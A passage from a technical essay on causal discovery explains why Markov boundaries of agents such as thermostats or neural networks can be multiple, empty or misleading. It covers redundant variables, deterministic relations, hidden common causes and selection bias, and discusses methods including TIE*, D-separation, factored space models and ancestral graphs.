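| Exclusive-or of two fair coins | one, with both coins | nothing | both coins |
| A, which has a copy B | {A} and {B} | A or B | nothing |
| Exclusive-or of two fair coins, each with a copy | four | nothing | nothing |

The ambiguity disappears if B is an imperfect copy of A. If B disagrees with A in 1% of records, {A} is the only boundary, because A still provides 0.025 bits of information about T once B is known, while B provides none once A is known. Finding this boundary then requires enough records to detect a dependence about twenty times weaker than the original 0.53 bits.

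### Redundancy without copying

Two variables can be interchangeable as predictors of T without being functions of each other. Let A be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. T is 1 in 90% of the cases where A is 0 and in 10% of the others. B is 0 whenever A is 0, and otherwise a separate coin toss makes it 1 or 2. If B is 1, A could be 1 or 2, and if A is 1, B could be 1 or 2. But T depends only on whether A is 0, and either variable is enough to tell whether it is. Each provides 0.48 bits of information about T, and neither adds any once the other is known, so {A} and {B} are again both boundaries.

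Information equivalence is relative to a target. B can replace A for predicting T, but not for predicting a variable that depends on whether A is 1 or 2. Agents often act on a coarse summary of what they sense. For example, a thermostat may respond only to whether the room is below a set point. Any other logged variables that reveal the same summary can then replace the sensor in the boundary of the agent's action.

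*Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) gives an example in which A affects both B and T, and T affects C. A, B and T each take three values, C takes two, and some combinations of values are impossible. T has two boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}, although neither A nor B determines the other. Only {A, C} contains T's cause. A program that returned {B, C} would have the best possible predictors of T but would wrongly name B as the cause.

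Whenever a target has several boundaries, some combinations of values are impossible. *Causal Inference in Degenerate Systems* (Wang and Wang, 2017) proves that if a variable belongs to some of the boundaries but not all, then one of its possible values never occurs with some possible combination of values of the other variables. In the three-valued example above, A is never 0 when B is 1.

Redundancy can also be spread across many variables. Jiang and colleagues study embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. They treat two vectors as independent given a set of others if their parts that combinations of the set cannot reproduce are at right angles. There are usually far more words than dimensions, so the intersection property generally fails. For ten vectors in general position in three-dimensional space, any three of the other nine form a boundary of the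 tenth, which makes 84 boundaries. A log of ten readings that are all mixtures of three underlying quantities has the same problem.

### Finding all the boundaries

Statnikov and Aliferis were trying to explain why studies of the same disease kept producing different sets of genes that predicted it equally well. Some researchers blamed small samples. Statnikov and Aliferis proved that the sets with maximum predictive power and no redundant members are exactly the Markov boundaries of the disease variable, and wrote an algorithm, TIE*, to list them all:

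1. Run an ordinary boundary search on all the data. Call the result M.
2. Delete from the data one or more members of the boundaries found so far.
3. Run the same search on the remaining variables.
4. If the new set predicts the target as well as M does, keep it as another boundary.
5. Try other deletions until none are left. Skip any that includes everything in an earlier deletion that produced no equally good set, since removing more variables cannot restore lost information.

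Suppose the log contains the coin A, its copy B, and C, a noisy effect of T. The search first finds {A, C}. With A removed, it finds {B, C}, which predicts T equally well, so TIE* keeps it. With C removed, it finds {A} or {B}, which predicts T worse, so TIE* skips every other deletion that includes C. With both A and B removed, it finds only {C}, which also predicts T worse. TIE* stops with two boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}.

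Step 4 compares each new set with M because two sets can predict T equally well without either being a blanket. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos give the example of a T that is the sum of two independent normal variables with the same variance. Each variable alone predicts T equally well, but the only boundary contains both. M holds all the information about T in the data, so a set that matches M must hold all of it too. This comparison requires a measure of prediction that reflects all the information, which accuracy does not. If T is 1 in 90% of the cases where X is 1 and in 60% of the cases where X is 0, the best guess is always 1. When X is 1 half the time, that guess is right 75% of the time, whether or not X is known.

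TIE* also works only if the search it repeats finds a correct boundary in every reduced version of the data. If that search is greedy, TIE* misses exclusive-or relationships too. The number of boundaries can also be a problem, since a target with ten neighbours has 1,024 boundaries if each neighbour has one copy. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos designed an alternative, a greedy search that backtracks to try the other candidates at each step without repeating earlier tests. It has the same guarantees as TIE* and was often orders of magnitude faster in their experiments.

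Statnikov and Aliferis first tested TIE* on simulated data in which the target had 72 known boundaries. It recovered all 72, whether the data had 30 variables or 1,000. An older method, which deletes every variable it has found and searches again, recovered only one, because all 72 boundaries share a variable. KIAMB, a randomised version of IAMB, recovered none because it needed more data.

The second test used data simulated from a network modelled on real gene measurements, in samples of 300 to 30,000. The number of equally predictive sets fell at first, as larger samples ruled out sets that had only seemed as good as the rest. From 4,500 samples up it stayed between 160 and 644, so collecting nearly seven times as much data did not reduce the ambiguity. Some of these sets contained smaller sets from the same output, so they can't all be boundaries, but between 53 and 279 contained no smaller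 set. Statnikov and Aliferis conclude that some of the ambiguity comes from small samples and the rest from redundancy in the network itself. Very small differences in prediction could still look like ties at 30,000 samples, so some of the remaining ties may not be exact.

Real data often appear to have several boundaries too. Statnikov and colleagues ran nine algorithms that look for several boundaries on 13 data sets from different fields. By Wang and Wang's count, every algorithm reported several boundaries in at least six of the data sets, and all nine agreed that there were several in four. Four is the safer figure, because limited data can produce apparent ties where none exist. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) found that with 1,000 records per task, many sets other than the true boundary predicted better than the full set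 of columns.

### What all the boundaries agree on

If T depends on X given all the other variables, then those other variables are not a blanket. No smaller set without X can be a blanket either, because adding variables to a blanket always gives another blanket. So X belongs to every boundary. If instead T is independent of X given all the others, then the others are a blanket, and they contain a boundary without X. Wang and Wang conclude that total conditioning keeps exactly the variables that belong to every boundary. The empty result of total conditioning in the copy example is therefore correct as a list of the variables {A} and {B} share.

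Variables that belong to every boundary are also real causal neighbours, even without faithfulness, as long as the causal Markov condition holds and the log has no hidden common causes or selection. Under these conditions, the causal neighbourhood is a blanket, so it contains at least one boundary and therefore every variable that all the boundaries share.

The union of all the boundaries is less reliable. It includes stand-ins such as B as well as real neighbours. It contains every neighbour if the neighbourhood is one of the boundaries, as in Statnikov and Aliferis's example, but it can miss neighbours when dependences cancel. In the earlier example where X affects Y and Z, X's only boundary is {Z}, so the union leaves out Y.

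Wang and Wang suggest reporting the variables that appear in some but not all boundaries as "potential causes". They also prove that a numerical score can't settle which of them are real. They ask three things of any measure of how strongly X affects T:

- it changes only slightly when the distribution changes slightly;
- it is zero if T has a single boundary that leaves X out;
- it is at least some fixed positive amount if T has a single boundary that includes X.

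In the copy example, suppose B contains rare random errors. T's only boundary is then {A}, so the score for A must be at least, say, 0.53 bits, however rare the errors are. If the errors are in A instead, T's only boundary is {B}, and the score for A must be zero. As the errors become rarer, both distributions approach the one in which A and B always agree. The score for A in that distribution would have to be both zero and at least 0.53 bits. Someone who knows that B does not cause T can avoid this contradiction by leaving B out of the analysis.

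### Testing whether the boundary is unique

Wang and Wang prove that a target T has a single boundary exactly when the variables that pass total conditioning together form a blanket. When T is the exclusive-or of two coins, both coins pass and together form a blanket, so the boundary is unique. With a coin and its copy, nothing passes, and the empty set isn't a blanket because T depends on A. The program can therefore detect that its empty answer is incomplete.

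Testing this directly takes a lot of data, because total conditioning holds so many variables fixed. Wang and Wang therefore recommend finding one boundary, then deleting each of its members in turn and searching again. If the target is independent of the original boundary given a new one, the target has at least two boundaries. To find the original boundary without assuming the composition property, they start with all the variables and repeatedly remove the one with the weakest dependence on the target given the rest. They stop when every remaining variable is dependent on the target given the others.

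Wang and Wang ran 500 simulations at each of several sample sizes from 300 to 30,000, with ten binary candidate variables. In the hardest setting, T usually followed the exclusive-or of two coins, and both coins had exact copies. (Wang and Wang list two boundaries here, but replacing only one of the coins with its copy gives two more.) Their test did best in the exclusive-or settings, while a version that used KIAMB to find the boundaries failed there. When they instead checked each member by total conditioning, the test wrongly reported several boundaries until the sample size approached 10,000. If a test misses a real dependence, the result counts as evidence that the variable is dispensable, so too little data makes a unique boundary look ambiguous.

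In *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, Kraus, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran TIE* on 1,015 measurements from 707 people aged 71 or over to predict who would be alive two, five and ten years later. They found 115 boundaries for survival at five years, each with 13 to 15 variables, and ten for survival at ten years. At two years, every boundary included four small RNA molecules, a measure of everyday physical function, and a count of HDL cholesterol particles, either the total or only the small ones.

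Death has no effects among the measurements, so a boundary of survival should contain only causes. Kraus and colleagues interpret the variables that appear in every boundary as direct causes, assuming that no common cause went unmeasured. They regard the others as a mixture of causes and stand-ins for causes, which a few targeted experiments could separate. The approach is sound, but many of their 115 boundaries may be artefacts of having only 707 people. In Statnikov and Aliferis's simulations, the number of equally predictive sets did not settle until there were 4,500 samples. In Kraus and colleagues' model, changing all the potential causes to favourable values also raises two-year survival from 73% to 99.6% in a separate group of participants, whose average age was 78. This effect is implausibly large, which suggests that some of the variables are signs of good health, not causes of it.

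### Redundant sensors and logged copies of an agent's state

Suppose the thermostat's log includes a second sensor that always gives the same reading as the first, but the switch is wired only to the first. The switch now has two boundaries, each containing the heater, the button and one of the sensors. Greedy search returns one of these boundaries, and it may well be the one with the unconnected sensor. Total conditioning returns only the heater and the button, so the switch appears to act without any sensory input.

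Suppose a controller reads three sensors and follows the majority. As long as all three agree, its log is the same as that of a controller that reads only one. The data then support three equally good boundaries, each with a single sensor, and none includes all the sensors the controller uses. Records from a day when one sensor failed would help, as would an experiment that set one sensor by hand.

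The same problem arises when someone studies a trained model from logs of its inputs and outputs. Chen and Bhatia (2025) prove in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* that total conditioning finds exactly the inputs that directly cause a model's predictions if every combination of input values has positive probability. If two inputs always have the same value, this condition fails and total conditioning drops both.

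Critch's infiltration measure doesn't distinguish a real sensor from its copy either. Suppose a program assigns the unconnected sensor to the passive boundary and the connected one to the environment. Once the unconnected sensor's reading is known, the connected one adds no information about the switch's next position, so infiltration is zero, as it would be under the correct assignment. But tampering with the connected sensor would change what the switch does without touching the boundary the program drew. An AI system instructed to respect that boundary would have no reason to leave the connected sensor alone.

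A logged copy of the agent's own state causes a worse problem, because it produces a unique boundary that leaves out most of the causal neighbourhood. Suppose the log includes a diagnostic record that always equals the switch's position. Once the record is known, no other variable adds information about the switch, so the record is the switch's only boundary, and both greedy search and total conditioning return it. In one of Wang and Wang's examples, which has the same structure, four variables form two identical pairs, and each variable's unique boundary is the other variable in its pair. Listing all the boundaries with TIE* does not help. If TIE* deletes the record, it finds the sensor, the heater and the button, then rejects them because they predict the switch less well than the record did. Someone has to notice that the record is a copy and remove it before the search begins.

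A copy of the inside stored in the environment also distorts exfiltration, which Critch measures for someone who already knows the present boundary and environment. If the copy is up to date, that person already knows the inside, so exfiltration is zero whatever the system does, and the waste heat that warmed the thermostat's sensor would not be counted. If the logger writes the copy one step late, each new entry reveals the inside as it was a step earlier, and exfiltration equals all the uncertainty that person had about it, up to one bit per step for a circuit with two states. Treating the record as part of the active boundary corrects the measurement for a late copy, because Critch's formula does not count what the inside reveals about the system's own next actions. It doesn't help with an up-to-date copy, because the formula also holds the present active boundary fixed, and that boundary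 would now include the copy.

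## When variables are fixed functions of one another

When one recorded variable determines the value of another, the second is a fixed function of the first, and researchers call the relation deterministic. The simplest case is a diagnostic record that always equals the switch's position. Most logs also contain less obvious cases. A total depends only on its parts, an alarm flag depends only on the reading that triggers it, and a program's output often depends only on its input.

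### A fixed function in the middle of a chain

The thermostat is again in its test chamber, now with the override button disconnected. The sensor X takes four equally likely values: very cold, cold, warm and hot. The switch Y is on exactly when X is very cold or cold. The heater Z runs in 90% of cases when the switch is on and in 10% when it is off. The causal graph is the chain X → Y → Z.

The sensor reading X determines the switch's position Y, so once X is known, Y adds no information about the heater Z, and Y ⊥ Z | X. The chain also implies X ⊥ Z | Y. The PC algorithm starts with all three links. It correctly deletes the link between sensor and heater, because they are independent given the switch, but then deletes the real link between switch and heater, because they are independent given the sensor. The heater ends up with no links, although the switch's position provides 0.53 bits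 of information about it. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, use this chain to show that PC is unsound when variables are fixed functions of one another.

At least this error can be detected, because the graph that PC returns implies that switch and heater are independent, but PC's first round of tests found them dependent.

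A boundary search does no better. The heater has two boundaries, {sensor} and {switch}, because both carry the same information about it. The switch has only one, {sensor}, because no uncertainty about the switch remains once the sensor reading is known. If the button is reconnected, the switch's causal neighbourhood is the sensor, the heater and the button, but its boundary is still the sensor alone.

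The same holds for any agent whose action is a fixed function of recorded inputs. The action's Markov boundary contains inputs, or stand-ins for them, and none of the action's effects. Occasional errors bring the effects back into the boundary, but they add little information. If the switch failed to follow its sensor in 1% of records, the heater would add about 0.025 bits about the switch to what the sensor provides.

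Marx and Mooij's weaker version of faithfulness covers the exclusive-or of two coins but not the chain. It requires any two members of a trio to be dependent given the third, and in the chain the switch and heater are independent given the sensor. Marx and colleagues list deterministic relations among the ways that adjacency-faithfulness fails and refer readers to other work on them.

### A graph rule that allows for fixed functions

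Geiger, Verma and Pearl state in *d-Separation* that the d-separation rule is complete, meaning that any independence it misses fails in at least one distribution that fits the graph. For the chain, a thermostat with an unreliable switch gives one such distribution. Knowing that the switch is reliable rules out that distribution, so more independences follow from the same graph.

Geiger and Pearl, in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, extended the rule to use this knowledge. A path is now also blocked if the variables held fixed settle the value of any variable on it, including the two at its ends. Geiger, Verma and Pearl later named the extended rule D-separation, with a capital D. (The rule needs one exception that Geiger and Pearl's wording leaves out. Holding a collider fixed obviously settles its value, but still opens the path.)

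In the chain, a single arrow connects the switch to the heater. Fixing the sensor also fixes the switch, which is one end of this path, so the path is blocked under D-separation. Suppose the switch also controls an indicator lamp that sometimes fails. Ordinary d-separation leaves the path heater ← switch → lamp open when only the sensor is held fixed. D-separation correctly treats the path as blocked, since the heater and lamp are independent given the sensor.

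An analyst who knows that the switch is a function of the sensor can therefore predict that the switch and heater will be independent given the sensor, whether or not a link joins them. The test that misled PC is thus no reason to delete the link.

D-separation uses the fact that a variable is a function of its causes, but ignores which function it is. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) describes this as leaving the functions in general position. Let S be the exclusive-or of two coins A and B, and let B also control a lamp that sometimes fails. S and A together determine B, so B and the lamp are independent given S and A. D-separation misses this because it treats S as a function of A and B but doesn't use the fact that S and A determine B. The independence depends on the function. If S were 1 only when both coins landed heads, then seeing S = 0 and A = tails would leave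 B unknown.

### Leakage when the present fixes the future

Critch's infiltration is a conditional mutual information, so it can be written as a difference between two uncertainties:

I(next V, next A ; E | V, A, P) = H(next V, next A | V, A, P) − H(next V, next A | V, A, P, E),

where V, A, P and E are again the inside, the active boundary, the passive boundary and the environment, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Y. In a deterministic world the four together fix the next state, so the last term is zero. Infiltration then equals the uncertainty left in the agent's next state given its own present state and boundary. A program that looks for low infiltration in such a world is simply looking for parts that are good predictors of themselves.

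How much uncertainty is left depends on how the environment varied. Suppose the agent's next bit is the exclusive-or of its sensor bit and a bit in the environment, and the sensor bit is a fair coin. The mechanism is the same in every row of this table:

| How often the environment bit matches the sensor bit | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

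In the last row the agent's next bit is always 0. The environment still acts on the agent directly, so flipping only the environment bit would flip the agent's next bit. This effect doesn't appear in the log because every change in the environment also appeared in the sensor.

In a deterministic world, all uncertainty comes from the starting state, so infiltration has no value until someone chooses a distribution over starting states. If the starting state is fully known, every later state is known too, so every way of dividing the world into agent, boundary and environment has zero leakage in both directions.

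An analyst with a single recorded history can instead treat its time steps as separate records. This usually gives some variation, but it fails if the proposed agent contains a clock, a step counter or anything else that never returns to an earlier value. Each state of the agent then occurs only once in the recording, so the agent's present state determines its next recorded state. Infiltration is again zero, however strongly the environment acts on the agent.

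### Continuous variables and infinite leaks

Continuous variables cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent's next state is its sensor reading plus 0.01E, where E is an environment variable that is independent of the sensor and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. E has only a tiny direct effect on the agent, but subtracting the sensor reading from the next state and multiplying by 100 recovers E exactly. Given the sensor reading, the next state therefore carries an infinite amount of information about E.

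Real instruments have errors, which make the number finite. If the recorded next state includes normal noise with standard deviation σ, infiltration is

½ log₂(1 + (0.01/σ)²) bits.

| Measurement noise σ | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.0001 | 6.6 |

Once the noise is well below 0.01, each further tenfold reduction in it adds about 3.3 bits to the measured leak. Critch's definition tolerates small leaks, but with a tolerance of, say, 0.1 bits, this agent would pass when measured with a noisy instrument and fail when measured with a precise one. Measuring the leak in the units of the state avoids this, because the agent's next state moves by 0.01 when E moves by one standard deviation, whatever the instrument. However, movements in temperature and voltage can't be added without first choosing how to convert between them.

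Noise in the recorded boundary can instead make a leak appear where there is none. Suppose the sensor tracks E exactly, and the agent's next state is the sensor reading plus internal noise of standard deviation 0.1. E then affects the agent only through the sensor. But if the log records the sensor with an error of 0.1, E still helps to predict the next state, because it reveals the sensor's true reading. The measured infiltration is about 0.5 bits per step, roughly seventy times the value for the real leak at the same noise level.

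### Trained neural networks

A trained neural network run without randomness is deterministic, and researchers can record it completely. Its activations, the numbers its internal units compute, are all functions of the input. Given the input, each activation is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. Any two activations are therefore independent given the input, even if one feeds directly into the other.

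In a purely layered network, each layer is computed only from the layer before it. The activations of any complete layer therefore determine the output, and once they are known, the input adds no information about it. Because every complete layer separates the input from the output perfectly, a network with 50 internal layers has at least 50 such boundaries, and conditional independence gives no reason to choose one over another.

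The same problem affects a search for the boundary of a single unit. For a unit in layer 6, each of layers 1 to 5 is a blanket, and so is the input. Total conditioning returns the empty set, because the variables other than the one being tested always include a complete earlier layer, which fixes the unit's value.

In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each block adds its output to a running total. The running total after any block separates what comes before it from what comes after, though the block's output alone does not, so there are as many boundaries as in a purely layered network. Choosing the narrowest boundary would pick out the bottleneck in a network built to compress its input, but it doesn't single out a boundary in most transformers either, because their running total has the same width throughout.

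Adding random noise to every activation would break the ties, because the input would no longer determine layer 5, and layer 5 would then carry information about a unit in layer 6 that the input does not. But the noise would change the network, and the amount of noise would again affect how strong each dependence looks. Language models usually pick their output words at random, so a log of those words contains real variation even though each step of internal computation is deterministic.

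The number of recorded layers matters more here than whether the output is deterministic. Chen and Bhatia's theorem recovers the inputs that directly affect a model's predictions. It works for deterministic models because it leaves out the internal activations and requires the inputs to vary freely.

### Removing, merging and detecting fixed functions

One early remedy is to remove every variable that is a function of others and learn a graph of the rest. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) list it among several in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*. In the test chamber, it removes the switch and leaves a link from sensor to heater. The graph is accurate for the remaining variables, but it omits the switch, which is the agent's decision and therefore matters to somebody looking for agents.

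Another remedy is to merge variables. If the sensor and switch form a single variable with two components, that variable depends on the heater, and the link between them survives. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for climate data, where a variable might be the sea surface temperature at every point of a grid. Relations within a group can then be deterministic, or nearly so, without affecting the links between groups.

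Merging has three drawbacks. First, the result doesn't show which component of a merged variable is the cause. Second, tests on variables with many components need a lot of data, so people often replace a group with its average, which can lose independences. Suppose X affects only the first of two components of Y, and that component alone affects Z. X and Z are independent given both components, but given only their average, X still carries information about Z. Ninad and colleagues offer a program that adjusts the averaging until the independences among the summaries agree well enough with those among the full groups. The third drawback is the most serious for finding agents, because Ninad and colleagues assume that the user already knows which variables belong together, and that is what the search is meant to find.

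*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to learn the groups from data. It assumes that a smaller number of hidden factors generates the detailed variables, and proves that a method based on factorising a matrix of zeros and ones recovers those factors, up to simple changes in how they are expressed. Recovering how the factors affect one another requires further assumptions.

Other programs keep all the variables but try to detect which are functions of others. Yang and colleagues describe versions of PC and of greedy search that do this with extra independence tests or by estimating conditional entropy, the quantity H(X | Y) above. If the switch has zero entropy given the sensor, a program can disregard any independence it finds between the switch and another variable while holding the sensor fixed. However, small samples can make unrelated variables look like functions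 of one another. In 1,000 records of 21 independent fair coins, almost every record has its own combination of the last 20, so the simplest estimate of the first coin's entropy given the others is about 0.0005 bits, when the true value is 1 bit. Yang and colleagues also criticize most of this work for not establishing which graphs the adapted methods can identify and for ignoring hidden common causes.

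An analyst who already knows which variables are fixed functions of others doesn't need to detect them. Günther and colleagues combine records from several river basins and add a label for each basin, which stands in for unrecorded differences between basins. The label determines the basin's altitude, so holding the label fixed would make altitude look irrelevant to the river's flow. Their program therefore looks for the effects of altitude first, without the label, and then tests whether the label explains anything more. As a result, the program can't use the label to check the links from the first step. If altitude acted on the flow only through some unrecorded feature of the basin, the program would report a direct link from altitude to flow.

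### Scores and the shape of the function

Score-based methods compare whole graphs by how well they fit the data, minus a penalty for complexity. On the sensor, switch and heater, they avoid PC's mistake because a graph with an isolated heater fits badly. The graphs sensor → switch → heater and switch ← sensor → heater fit equally well, so their scores differ only in the penalty. Predicting the heater takes two probabilities if its parent is the switch and four if its parent is the sensor. A common penalty subtracts about 5 bits per probability for 1,000 records, so the graph that links the switch to the heater scores 10 bits higher.

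That answer is correct, but the data don't establish it. If the heater were wired to the sensor and responded to the same two ranges of temperature, and the switch were only an indicator, the data would be identical and the score would still favor the link from the switch. Scores can also fail on continuous data. The usual score for normally distributed variables grows without limit as a linear fit approaches perfection, so every graph that links two exactly proportional variables has an infinite score.

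For linear systems, Yang and colleagues instead model each recorded variable as a mixture of independent random sources, and use the mixtures to work out which variables could cause which. Their method allows both hidden common causes and deterministic relations, such as a third variable determined by two others. The sources must be separable by a method such as independent component analysis, which in its ordinary versions requires that they not be normally distributed. Every effect must also contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. A variable that is a function of a single cause, like Y in the chain, fails this requirement.

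When one variable is a curved function of another, the shape of the curve can reveal which is the cause, as Yang and colleagues recount from earlier work. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Y = X². Y's values pile up near 0, where the reverse function, the square root, is also steepest. If Y were the cause, this match between its distribution and the function would be a coincidence, so X is the more plausible cause. A straight-line function gives no such clue.

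### Factored space models

The remedies above keep the causal graph and try to prevent the errors that fixed functions cause. Factored space models replace the graph with a list of independent background factors, like a set of separate coin tosses, and treat every variable as a function of those factors. A variable that is a function of another then needs no special treatment. Mayer extends the theory from variables with finitely many values to variables of any kind.

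The central concept is a variable's history, which is the smallest set of factors that settles its value. Two variables with no factor in common in their histories are independent. Holding a variable Z fixed at a value z changes the histories. The history of X given Z = z is the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements among the outcomes where Z = z:

- the factors in the set settle the value of X;
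- every combination of their values that can occur is compatible with every combination of the other factors' values that can occur.

The exclusive-or shows why the second requirement is needed. Let the factors be two coins, A and B, and let S be their exclusive-or, so the coins match when S is 0. Given S = 0, A alone determines its own value, but A can be heads only if B is heads, so the history of A must include both coins. The same is true of B, so the two histories overlap, and A and B are dependent given S.

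Mayer calls X and Y structurally independent given Z when their histories given Z do not overlap. The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are independent given Z under every distribution that keeps the factors independent (and, for continuous variables, does not give positive probability to outcomes that had none). This theorem is the counterpart of the completeness of d-separation for graphs.

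The thermostat chain can be modelled with two factors, one that sets the sensor and one that determines whether the heater follows the switch. Given the sensor reading, the switch is constant, so its history is empty and can't overlap with the heater's. The model therefore implies the independence that caused PC's error. It also implies the independence that D-separation did not capture, because the history of B given S and A is empty as well.

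The theory also lets an analyst test functions of the recorded variables, whereas a graph-based method tests only the variables themselves. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a noisy reading of it is wrong in 10% of cases. From these two variables alone, PC can't determine which is the cause. Whether the reading is wrong is independent of the coin but not of the reading, because a reading of heads is wrong 5% of the time and a reading of tails 21%. Mayer proves that if V₁ is independent of the sum V₁ + V₂, and this is no numerical coincidence, then V₁ is a direct or indirect cause of V₂. The same proof works with exclusive-or in place of the sum. Here the exclusive-or of the coin and the reading indicates whether the reading is wrong, so an analyst can conclude that the coin affects the reading.

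The condition about coincidence is a new form of faithfulness, and designed systems can violate it too. In a one-time pad, the message is the exclusive-or of the key and the encrypted text. The message is independent of the key and, because the key is uniformly random, also of the encrypted text. The argument therefore applies in both directions and implies that the key and the encrypted text cause each other. Mayer's proof also assumes that every recorded variable has some randomness of its own, so it doesn't cover the thermostat chain, though the theory can describe that chain.

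Mayer leaves general methods for discovering causes to future work and says it is unclear how the theory would extend to continuous-time processes. For agent boundaries, the theory's main advantage is that it separates the mechanism from the frequencies in the data. In the example where the agent's next bit is the exclusive-or of a sensor bit and an environment bit, suppose those two bits are the factors. Given the sensor bit, the agent's next bit and the environment bit then have the same history, so there is a leak whatever the probabilities. This assumes that the two factors can vary independently. If they always matched in the log, a single factor that sets both would describe the data equally well, and that model has no leak.

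## When common causes are hidden or the sample is selected

Most of the failures so far occurred in logs that included every relevant variable and every case, but real logs usually omit some of both. Hidden common causes and selection can each bring variables with no causal link to the target into its Markov boundary, and selection can also remove real causes and effects from it.

### One hidden cause, and two in a row

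Two neighbouring houses have heaters, X and Y. The weather is cold half the time, and each heater runs when it is cold and stays off otherwise, except for independent random errors in 10% of cases. If the log leaves out the weather, the heaters match in 82% of records, and each provides 0.32 bits of information about the other. Each heater is then in the other's Markov boundary, although switching one on by hand would not affect the other. If the log included the weather, each heater's boundary would contain only the weather.

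Two hidden causes can bring in variables that are not even correlated with the target. Suppose U and W are independent hidden variables with variance 1, U affects X and Y, and W affects Y and Z:

X = U + noise, Y = U + W + noise, Z = W + noise,

where each noise term also has variance 1. X and Z are independent. But Y is a collider, so holding it fixed links them. For a given Y, a high X suggests that U was high, which means W was probably low, so Z tends to be low. The correlation between X and Z given Y is −0.2, and X's boundary is {Y, Z}. X neither affects nor is affected by any recorded variable.

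The row can be extended, with each recorded variable sharing one hidden cause with the next. Every variable then belongs to every other's boundary, however far apart they are. In a long row built this way, the correlation between two neighbours, with all other recorded variables held fixed, is 0.38. It is −0.15 for variables two places apart and 0.06 for variables three places apart, and it never reaches zero.

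### Noisy readings of a hidden state

Suppose a log contains a thermometer's reading every minute but not the true temperature. The temperature each minute depends only on the temperature a minute earlier, and each reading depends only on the temperature at that moment. Two readings ten minutes apart are then connected by a path through the temperatures over those ten minutes. No other reading lies on this path, so no set of readings can block it. The readings in between help to estimate the temperature but don't determine it, so more distant readings still add information. In general, each reading's Markov boundary is therefore all the other readings.

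The dependence weakens quickly with distance in time. If temperatures a minute apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the thermometer's noise has the same variance as the temperature, adjacent readings have a correlation of 0.17 with all the others held fixed. This correlation falls by 37% with each further minute, to less than 0.003 at ten minutes. With 10,000 independent recordings of the series, a program would find about four readings on either side of the target, and with a million it would find about nine. The boundary it reports therefore keeps growing as the data grow and never settles on anything causal.

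Two extreme cases are exceptions. If the thermometer were exact, each reading's boundary would be its two immediate neighbours. If the temperature at each minute were independent of the temperature at other minutes, the boundary would be empty. Recording the temperature itself would reduce each reading's boundary to the temperature at that minute.

Behavioural logs usually contain what an animal or a program sensed and did, but not its memory. Past perceptions affect this hidden state, which in turn affects later actions. An action's Markov boundary can then include perceptions from long before, as though the agent were responding to them directly.

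### How selection creates links and hides them

If a log of many tosses of two fair coins keeps only the cases where at least one lands heads, three equally likely combinations remain. When the second coin is heads, the first is heads half the time, and when the second is tails, the first is always heads. Each coin now provides 0.25 bits of information about the other, so each is in the other's Markov boundary. Whether the log keeps a case is an effect of both coins, so selecting cases this way conditions on a collider.

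More data do not solve this problem. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, distinguish it from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. They represent selection by a variable S that equals 1 for every case in the data. An analyst can test whether X and Y are independent given S = 1, but not whether they are independent in the whole population.

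Selection can also remove a real link. Suppose the logger in the thermostat's test chamber runs only while the heater is running. The heater never varies in this log, so it cannot be in any variable's boundary. The switch and the button are independent in the chamber, but in the log they share 0.13 bits of mutual information. The switch's boundary in the log therefore contains only the button, which the switch does not affect, and omits the heater, which it does.

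Partial loss of variation is more common. Suppose Y equals X plus noise with the same variance as X. Their correlation is 0.71, which a couple of dozen records would reveal. If the log includes only cases in a narrow band of X, so that X has a hundredth of its original variance, the correlation drops to 0.10, which again takes about 800 records to detect.

Spirtes and colleagues describe a harder case, a drug that affects survival in women but not in men. The correct causal graph for a sample of men therefore has no arrow from the drug to survival. Their method excludes such cases by assuming that the causal graph is the same for the selected cases, the unselected cases, and the whole population.

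### Records of survivors

Data about organisms, companies or running programs usually cover only those that still exist. Suppose half of all houses have good insulation, half independently have a powerful heater, and people abandon any house with neither. Every poorly insulated house that is still inhabited then has a powerful heater. It looks as though the owners bought better heaters to make up for poor insulation, although nobody did. This is a worrying error for someone searching for agents, because selection has produced what looks like regulation.

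Whether survival makes two independent traits dependent is determined by how they jointly affect the chance of surviving. Suppose that lacking either trait halves a house's chance of staying inhabited, and lacking both cuts it to a quarter. If the traits were independent among all houses, they remain independent among those still inhabited. In general, selection leaves two independent traits independent exactly when the chance of being selected is a product of one factor for each trait. Traits that protect against separate hazards, such as predators and disease, may meet this condition, but traits that make up for each other do not.

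Survivors also vary less in the conditions that affect survival. If a body temperature of 45°C is fatal, a log of living animals has no records at 45°C and no deaths, so it cannot show that temperature affects survival. Critch's definition of a living system requires decisions that keep the system in existence, so a search for such systems will nearly always use selected data, which omits the failures those decisions prevent.

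### Ancestral graphs

A maximal ancestral graph can represent these patterns, which an ordinary causal graph over the recorded variables often cannot. It has one node per recorded variable and none for hidden causes or selection. Thomas Richardson and Peter Spirtes proved that any causal graph with hidden and selection variables has an ancestral graph that implies the same independences among the recorded variables, a result that *Markov Equivalence Classes for Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (2013) summarises.

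The rule for joining variables is that two of them get an edge if no set of other recorded variables makes them independent in the selected data. The edge then takes one of three forms, where "affects" includes indirect effects:

- A → B if A affects B or selection, and B affects neither A nor selection;
- A ↔ B if neither affects the other or selection, which usually indicates a hidden common cause;
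- A – B if each affects the other or selection. Causes do not run in circles, so this edge occurs only where there is selection.

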